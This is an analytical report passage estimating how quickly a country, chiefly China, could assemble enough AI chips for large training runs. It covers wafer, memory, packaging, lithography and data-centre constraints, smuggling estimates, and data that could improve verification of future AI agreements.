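This may be why well-informed people disagreed about which limit mattered most. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said, "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." An analyst had just asked him about a rival packaging technology, so he had some reason to present the competition as welcome relief.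 But executives don't usually volunteer that they are holding back their customers, and other evidence supports him. Although *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ranks wafers and memory as the tightest inputs, it also notes that a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

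*Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from TechSoda, a newsletter that relies on figures from the market research firm TrendForce, forecast that the gap between packaging supply and demand would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, and described memory as the real limit. The forecast is compatible with Wei's remark, since a 10% shortfall would still hold customers back.

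Statements about demand are weaker evidence than they seem, because customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. Wei made this point in July, saying he believed what each customer told him but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Factory utilization figures are more reliable. According to CNAS, TSMC used only about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 but has been near or above 100% since late that year, partly by postponing maintenance. Memory makers have also said they can't meet demand, and in August Nvidia was testing versions of a future chip with less memory because of the shortage.

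All three inputs seem to have been short in 2026, with wafers and memory probably the tightest, though the order seems to have varied by company. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

### Why one number is not enough

Chip production has no single capacity figure like an enrichment plant's SWU per year. Doubling the supply of wafers may not increase the output of accelerators at all, whereas doubling the number of centrifuges halves the calculated breakout time. The number of accelerators a wafer yields also depends on their design, while a SWU is the same amount of work whether the plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material.

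Chip designers can save memory by putting less of it in each accelerator, just as an enrichment plant can save separative work by using more uranium feed. Nvidia had originally planned up to 1 TB of memory for each Rubin Ultra processor, due in the second half of 2027. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that in August the company was testing versions with less. Some samples had only 192 or 256 GB, less than the 288 GB on the current Rubin, according to the Korean news report *Nvidia Also Adjusts Specifications Amid HBM Shortage* (Kwon, 2026). Nvidia had not settled the final design.

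A party racing to finish one training run might accept a much larger cut than Nvidia's customers would. Its chips would spend more time waiting for data, so the run would need more of them. Whether the party finished sooner would depend on how much utilisation fell, which is hard to predict without knowing the model and the chip.

Outsiders also have to infer most of the flows. TSMC does not publish the number of wafers it makes, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. For 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion at $20,000 each gives about 400,000 wafers, fairly close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. Epoch AI's range of plausible prices, $17,000 to $22,000, gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. Estimates of packaging capacity come from industry analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* measures memory in dollars, so estimating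 the number of stacks also requires a price.

Each of the three flows puts a ceiling on output, whatever the other two are. If a government were confident that a party received no more than a million memory stacks a month, it could rule out more than 200,000 H100s a month without knowing anything about the party's wafers or yields. That ceiling assumes five stacks per chip, and it would rise to 250,000 if the party redesigned the chip to use four.

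## How quickly chip production can be expanded or converted

A state can shorten its breakout time by installing more centrifuges, as Iran could have done in 2016 with its stored IR-2m machines. A party short of AI chips can also expand production, but nearly every way of doing so takes longer than reinstalling stored centrifuges.

Most published lead times come from an analysis by Epoch AI and from C.C. Wei's remarks on TSMC's investor calls. For lithography machines, the usual source is *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel.

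| Way of expanding | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Switch wafers from phone chips to an existing AI chip | About 6 months to the first accelerators | Time a wafer takes to become an accelerator |
| Restart an idle line that still has its machines | At least 6 months | Same |
| Upgrade a factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Build a factory | 3 to 5 years | TSMC |
| Raise world output of EUV lithography machines from about 70 a year to 100 | Until about 2030 | Patel |

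### Moving wafers from phones to AI

A factory can switch from phone chips to AI chips by using different photomasks on the next wafer, but it can't convert a half-finished phone chip, because part of the circuit is already fixed. If the party already has an AI chip designed for that process, the first accelerators arrive about six months after the switch. Without a design, the wait is far longer. Wei told TSMC's investors in January that preparing a product for an advanced process takes two to three years.

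AI companies mostly bought TSMC's additional output in 2026, at higher prices, rather than taking wafers from phones. Smartphones brought in 32% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 55%. By the third quarter of 2026 the shares were 21% and 68%, according to Yicai. Total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period, so smartphone revenue fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion, while high-performance computing revenue grew by about $13 billion.

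The shift within the 3 nm process was probably larger. Patel says Apple used the vast majority of 3 nm output in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nm, which frees wafers for AI chips. He thinks phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up, but a government willing to commandeer factories could probably take more. SemiAnalysis's own estimate of 3 nm wafers for smartphones in 2026 works out to about 36,000 a month, enough for some 230,000 Rubin processors if memory and packaging could keep up.

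In ordinary business, contracts slow conversion more than the machinery does. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity late in 2025 and learned that it could have perhaps 5 to 10% more in 2026, with larger increases only from 2027. Patel inferred this from wafer orders and data-centre deals, so the details may be wrong.

### Idle and older lines

An idle line with working machines and trained staff needs little more than wafers and orders, so restarting it should take about as long as switching a line from phone chips to AI chips. TSMC has no idle 3 nm lines. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, it is sending some process steps to other factories to increase output from its existing lines.

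Older processes are a larger reserve of capacity. Nvidia made the A100, the H100's predecessor, on a 7 nm process, which doesn't need the scarcest lithography machines. Patel's interviewer suggested going back to it, since the A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an early Blackwell chip does only about three times as many. Patel replied that the gap is much wider in practice. A chip made on an older process has less computing power, so developers have to spread a model over more chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He says Blackwell is about twenty times better than the H100 at running some large models quickly, although both use the same generation of process. The loss is probably smaller for training, which is less sensitive to the delay of any single answer. Patel thinks companies might return to 7 nm if they became desperate enough for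 compute.

### Upgrading a factory

Most of the two years that Epoch AI gives for a major upgrade is spent waiting for machines. The lithography equipment, largely from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install it and raise the yield.

TSMC appears to have done better than this in 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, put TSMC's 3 nm capacity in Taiwan at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. It projected 180,000 by the end of 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 150,000. The newsletter Global Semi Research expected more than 200,000, including 25,000 from refitting an existing plant, Fab 15B, within a year. Both forecasts rely on supply-chain sources.

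The refit is quick because Fab 15B already has a workforce and a cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses chipmaking machines. TSMC also converts machines from its 5 nm lines to 3 nm, so it doesn't have to wait for ASML to build all the equipment. But TSMC makes the H100 and Blackwell on its 5 nm family of processes, so a party attempting a breakout might do better to keep producing those chips than to interrupt the line for a newer one.

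### Building a factory

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a cutting-edge factory because it includes time for permits. Construction alone took about two and a half years for American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020. Wei said on the July call that a company that also has to develop the manufacturing process needs five to seven years in all.

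Even TSMC, the company that knows most about building these plants, faces this delay. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected the money to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with most of the extra supply coming in 2028 and 2029.

Some recent projects look faster. In October Wei announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he also brought forward production at TSMC's second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. Announcement dates are a poor guide to lead times, though, because TSMC may have prepared a site long before announcing the factory. Plans can also change before production starts. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance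 and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* reports that TSMC first intended its second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, for 6 and 7 nm chips, then considered 4 nm and has now settled on 3 nm, with production starting in 2028.

With more money, chipmakers can build more factories at once much more easily than they can shorten the time each one takes. Wccftech's *TSMC Doubles Down on 2nm With Five Fabs Ramping at Once* describes five 2 nm factories starting up together and plans for nine new or converted factories a year, twice the earlier pace.

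### The lithography limit

All of these factories need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Patel estimates how many it takes to supply a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

- The chips need about 55,000 wafers on the 3 nm process. Each passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million exposures.
- Another 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.
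- A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. These machines must work for a whole year to supply one gigawatt, and can then supply another. They cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt itself.

Chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expects ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to roughly 700. If chipmakers used them only for AI chips, they could make 200 gigawatts' worth a year. He ignores improvements in the machines' speed, which would raise that figure.

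ASML can't easily speed up production. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so making 70 machines a year takes more than 1,200 mirrors. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no equipment bottleneck because it plans with its suppliers well in advance. This is compatible with Patel's view that lithography will become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029.

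The limit matters far more for the growth of the whole industry than for one training run. At SemiAnalysis's figure of six or seven processors per wafer, a gigawatt is about 350,000 Rubin processors. Patel puts each at roughly 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or five H100s, so they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days. Making the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would occupy one EUV machine for about ten weeks. The shortage would hardly affect a party that owns a few EUV machines and the rest of the supply chain, but a party with no machines would have to wait over a year for delivery, if export controls let it buy one at all.

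### Data centres and electricity

New chips also need data centres to run in. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and a much larger one or its power plant two to three. xAI built its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 H100s in 122 days, and Patel says Amazon has finished data centres in eight months. Meta's planned Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

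*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, considers how much faster a government could go if the United States pooled private AI chips and spent as large a share of its GDP on the project as it did on the Apollo programme. By the end of 2027 the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

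Berg and Ho think a government could speed up the construction of chip clusters more easily than that of power plants, since plants of over 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. They suggest redirecting electricity that others have already planned. Developers intended to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put its own orders first or requisition power from existing plants. They therefore expect chips to run short before electricity does.

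That conclusion depends on the 7.4 gigawatt figure, which is based on the generous assumption that chips working at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their rated power. A chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. At full rated power, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity. The real figure is probably somewhere in between.

Existing cloud companies are in an easier position because they started early. They told Wei that they had begun planning for electricity five or six years before. A party that decides today lacks this head start, although it can clear other work out of data centres it already controls.

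### Capacity as a function of time

With these lead times, the three capacities in the output formula (wafers W, memory stacks M and packaging slots K) become functions of time. If W₀ is the present number of finished wafers a month, and expansion i adds ΔWᵢ wafers a month after a lead time Lᵢ, then

W(t) = W₀ + the sum of ΔWᵢ over every expansion with Lᵢ ≤ t

Memory and packaging follow the same pattern. Output in month t is

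A(t) = y × min(W(t − a) × g / n, M(t − b) / h, K(t − c))

where a, b and c are the delays between each stage and the finished accelerator, about ten weeks for a finished wafer. The lead time Lᵢ has to include the 14 to 20 weeks that the first wafer spends in the factory.

The number of chips at work, N(t), also depends on electricity. Let N₀ be the chips the party starts with, E(t) the power available in its data centres and e the power each chip needs:

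N(t) = min(N₀ + all accelerators delivered by month t, E(t) / e)

The training run ends when the chip-months add up to the required total, which is about 540,000 H100-months for Grok 4.

Suppose a party has no AI chips but can immediately switch 2,000 wafers a month from phone chips to H100s. After a year, a refitted factory adds 5,000 wafers a month, and after three years, a new factory adds another 20,000. Each wafer gives 28 dies, the packaging yield is 95%, accelerators are finished six months after their wafers enter production, and memory, packaging and electricity are never in short supply. The table gives the months until the run is complete.

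| Training run | Switched wafers only | With the refit | With the refit and the new factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 51 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (Berg and Ho's project) | 96 | 62 | 56 |

A party training a run of today's size would finish before the refitted line started its first wafer, so only the switched wafers matter. The new factory helps only with the largest run, even though the example assumes it reaches full output immediately. Meanwhile, the largest runs elsewhere would keep growing. If they grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP, they would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 29 months, well before this party could. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, however, because each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time.

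The first row depends heavily on how quickly the party can build data centres. By month 11 it would have about 240,000 H100s, which need roughly 340 megawatts. Construction can overlap with the six-month wait for the first chips, so a party that built as fast as xAI would lose no time. If construction took 16 months, which Berg and Ho call very impressive for a project like Colossus, finished chips would sit in storage and the run would end after about 18 months instead of 11.

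Other steps overlap too. A chipmaker can order machines while it builds the cleanroom, and seek permits before it has the money. A large data centre can open one building at a time. But a chipmaker can't install machines before the cleanroom exists or raise its yield before the machines run, and packaging can't start until the dies are finished.

Fixed lead times also treat expansion as all or nothing, but a party can often pay to expand faster. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, instead puts adjustment costs on new computing capacity to represent the friction of expanding quickly. This describes a company with a budget better, though the physical waiting times in the formula are probably the better guide for a government that would pay almost any price.

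## An estimate for China and its margin of error

China is the obvious country to try the calculation on because it is the main target of export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, and several groups have already tried to estimate what it has. Their figures for new chips in 2026 differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because they treat memory differently.

### Chips already in the country

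An April 2026 count by ChinaTalk sorts China's computing capacity by how Chinese companies got it.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries through the cloud | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
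| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents, and Alibaba's chip unit, the next largest maker, made about 70,000.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all computing capacity inside China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

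Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. The first counts chips as they leave legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up nine tenths of that total, one involving $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro and the other involving chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts the allegations because courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the total up for undetected smuggling, guessing that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives 530,000 H100-equivalents.

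The second method starts with the 70 to 100 sellers that reporters found in China's grey market in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives an estimate of 700,000.

The combined range looks too narrow. Its lower end of 290,000 is above the lower ends of both routes, 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging two estimates reduces the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but both routes rely on some of the same press reports.

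ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling is not much of a check either, because both estimates build on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke. Trade statistics are better independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of its research, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

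Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, checked the national total from the demand side by estimating how much compute China's models would need for training and for serving users. He too got about 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared notes only after they had finished. Chinese official figures are lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second for June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 × 10¹⁸ for the end of that year, or 1.6 million H100s if that figure also refers to 16-bit operations. Capacity is unlikely to have doubled in six months, so the two official totals probably count different things.

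Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. The low ends add up to 1.25 million and the high ends to 3.3 million. That range is a little too wide, since the three figures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Rented chips are a separate matter because the company or country that hosts them could cut off access during a breakout. They may still be the best training hardware that Chinese developers have. They seem useful for large training runs despite ChinaTalk's doubts about distance, because the delays that matter in training are between chips in the same cluster, and a rented cluster is normally in one place. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that Alibaba trains its newest models in Southeast Asia, and a deal under which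 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents.

Legal imports could also resume. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, and the committee cited reports that more than 400,000 could reach China's leading AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported in the spring that none had shipped. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only in China, while Beijing had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

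### New chips and the memory for them

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend. Patel and colleagues published estimates of its output at SemiAnalysis in September 2025, and McGuire published his in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The newest estimate is in a September 2026 report by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Date | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 |
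|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | June 2025 | 200,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million, of which 240,000 with Chinese HBM |

The estimates for 2026 differ widely, mostly because they assume different amounts of memory for Huawei. Patel and colleagues assumed that foreign HBM would run out and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, although its chips carry 96 GB of memory each and the 910C carries 128 GB. Epoch AI's estimate also includes 1.26 million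 chips that use memory from elsewhere or a different kind of memory.

Part of that memory comes from a stockpile of about 13 million 16 GB stacks, which Chinese firms bought before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the rules and their enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or about 166 million GB. If one package in five failed, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips for HBM that Huawei smuggled in 2025, for a total of 430,000.

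The stockpile has worked much like Iran's low-enriched uranium, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on what Chinese factories make and what it can smuggle.

The largest group of chips in Epoch AI's count, 750,000 of them, doesn't use HBM. Huawei announced its own memory designs for the Ascend 950, its chip for 2026. Epoch AI thinks the first version, the 950PR, carries something close to the low-power memory used in phones, probably made by CXMT. This memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user's query, when the model reads the input, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little data from memory. The chip is poorly suited to training.

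The second version, the 950DT, has much faster memory and depends on HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC. According to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), a report from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, Huawei will also present its own HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027. A design adds no manufacturing capacity, though, and in April 2026 the House Select Committee said CXMT had still not reached mass production of HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips therefore depends on CXMT increasing its output quickly in the second half of the year.

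That figure depends heavily on assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

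Processor dies seem to be less of a problem. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to make Ascend dies on 7 nm-class processes. Outsiders don't know the yield. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a defect density that gives SMIC a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies usable. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At that defect density, a wafer would provide enough usable dies for about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s.

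This probably explains why Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C before it. McGuire takes the drop in speed as a sign of trouble at SMIC. The 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and the 910C does about three quarters as much. But in the example, a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice the total computing power of a wafer of 910C dies.

Even with those poor yields, the 1.5 million chips would take only about 8,600 wafers a month, or 14% of the monthly capacity of 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs that year if memory supply were not a constraint. The House Select Committee, however, says that SMIC has yet to make advanced processors in volume. Much of Huawei's output so far used some 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for a Chinese front company, so SMIC's ability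 to replace them is still partly untested. If the committee is right, the estimates of Huawei's output are too high.

The US officials' figure of 200,000 for 2025 is an outlier. It is plausible as an estimate of what China could have made without TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, but if SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI are right, it is far below what Huawei shipped. McGuire's median case also seems low for 2025.

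### Breakout time from the existing stock

The calculation uses two targets. The first is 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. The second is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest run would reach about a year later if training runs kept growing at their past rate. At 35% utilisation, these targets require 1.09 million and 5.4 million H100-months.

| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
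|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 1.25 million | 26 days | 4.3 months |
| Middle case | 2 million | 16 days | 2.7 months |
| High case | 3.3 million | 10 days | 1.7 months |

The stock has grown since then. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, and none of the older chips fail, the middle case will reach 2.9 million by the end of the year and the time needed for 10²⁷ FLOP will fall to 11 days. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad, so its output is staying in China.

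These are the shortest defensible times, and no government should plan on them. They assume that every AI chip in China, whoever owns it, is switched from its current use to a single training run.

### Breakout time from new output alone

New output matters if an agreement puts existing chips under monitoring and a party trains a model only on chips it makes afterwards. The three cases below use Epoch AI's figures for Huawei in 2026 and differ only in which memory Huawei can use. All three assume that each chip starts work as soon as it arrives and that production continues at a constant rate.

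| Memory available to Huawei | H100-equivalents a year | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 15 months | 33 months |
| Chinese HBM and the 950PR's slower memory | 500,000 | 7 months | 16 months |
| All of that and foreign HBM | 880,000 | 5 months | 12 months |

Output in the last row is seven times that in the first, but the training run takes only about a third as long. When chips start work as they arrive, the time is inversely proportional to the square root of output. An error in the production estimate therefore affects the time less than the same error in an estimate of the stock, because doubling the stock halves the time.

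The times in the middle case are probably too short, because they are based on the 950PR's arithmetic speed and don't account for its slow memory. The first row's time for the larger run is probably too long, because China's HBM production is growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If output rose steadily to that level over two years, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 19 months instead of 33. Other Chinese chip designers would add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's output, which would shorten every time in the table by about a tenth.

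Starting from empty factories would add about nine months. Epoch AI allows five months for manufacturing and four between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre.

### The largest sites

China's chips are spread over many sites, and most of them could not work on the same training run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of the country's total. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as many. In the middle case, that is more than half the computing capacity of all the chips in China.

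Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and hence how much power the computers inside could draw. One part of the campus had so few cooling towers that they ruled out AI chips there. At the buildings with dense cooling, vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades showed that the equipment was running. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, mostly 910Cs. They did not count chips directly at any step, and the 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000.

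| Site | H100-equivalents | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, low end of the range | 36,000 | 30 months | 12.6 years |
| Horinger, median | 81,000 | 13 months | 5.6 years |
| Horinger, high end of the range | 141,000 | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1 month | 5 months |

The Horinger times are probably too short. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C to be 60% as good as an H100 in practice, whereas its specifications suggest 76%. With the same gap in a long training run, Horinger would need 17 months for 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 13. Problems with Huawei's software may slow training even more. According to Epoch AI's September report, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about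 to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

Chinese companies have since reported more success. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the food-delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If they were all 910Cs, they would be equivalent to 38,000 H100s, about half of Horinger's total.

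Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. If a developer could train one model across all three, it would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over four months. A realistic breakout time for China in late 2026 is therefore between four months and a little over a year, unless the country moves chips from elsewhere into one data centre with enough space and electricity.

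China may have a large data center with power but few chips. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, described a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished building a one-gigawatt site for Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would hold nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Cottier and Bye, writing four months later, don't name the site among those that match Horinger, so most of it was probably still empty. A party that planned to concentrate its stock of chips would want a site like this, which could finish the smaller run in a little over two months if filled to capacity.

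### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case for existing stock, in which 2 million H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 days. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Breakout time | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips in the stock | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 20 to 15 days | 1.3 |
| Smuggled chips in the stock | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 20 to 11 days | 1.8 |
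| Utilisation | 25% to 50% | 23 to 11 days | 2 |
| Share of the stock that can work on one run | 4% (Horinger alone) to 100% | 13 months to 16 days | 25 |
| Size of the training run | 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 to 82 days | 50 |

The size of the run affects the breakout time most, but a government or the parties to an agreement would choose that size and could specify it. Among the inputs that analysts have to estimate, the share of chips that can work together matters far more than the rest. A perfect count of smuggled chips would change the breakout time by less than a factor of two, although smuggling has received most of the research effort, which makes sense if the aim is to enforce export controls.

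For new output alone, however, the largest uncertainty is memory, which moves the time for 10²⁷ FLOP between 5 and 15 months. Varying utilisation from 25% to 50% moves the middle case only between 6 and 8.5 months.

### What a better estimate would need

Several organisations already hold some of the missing data and could publish it or pass it to a government.

| Missing figure | Who could collect it |
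|---|---|
| Number of AI chips at each large site | Satellite analysts, who can estimate power from cooling equipment |
| How well Ascend chips perform in long training runs | Independent testers with access to a cluster, and Chinese developers in their technical papers |
| HBM output of CXMT and XMC | Makers of the equipment they use, and engineers who take finished chips apart |
| Foreign HBM still reaching China | South Korean and Taiwanese customs, Samsung and its distributors |
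| Smuggled accelerators | Nvidia and server makers from their sales and service records, and customs agencies comparing trade data |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Cloud companies, and the US Commerce Department if it required them to identify customers |
| SMIC's yield on Ascend dies | SMIC and Huawei |

Satellite analysis is the most developed method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using it as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements. Satellite imagery works well for finding a site and judging whether it is running, and less well for identifying the chips inside. It cannot show what the chips are computing.

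Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown of a 950DT would show whether CXMT's HBM is really in production. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled HBM rests on much weaker evidence. It treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as a sign of smuggling, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

The figures on rented chips exist but are private. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made cloud companies identify their customers, and ChinaTalk thinks the Commerce Department or Congress would have to revive it or adopt something like it.

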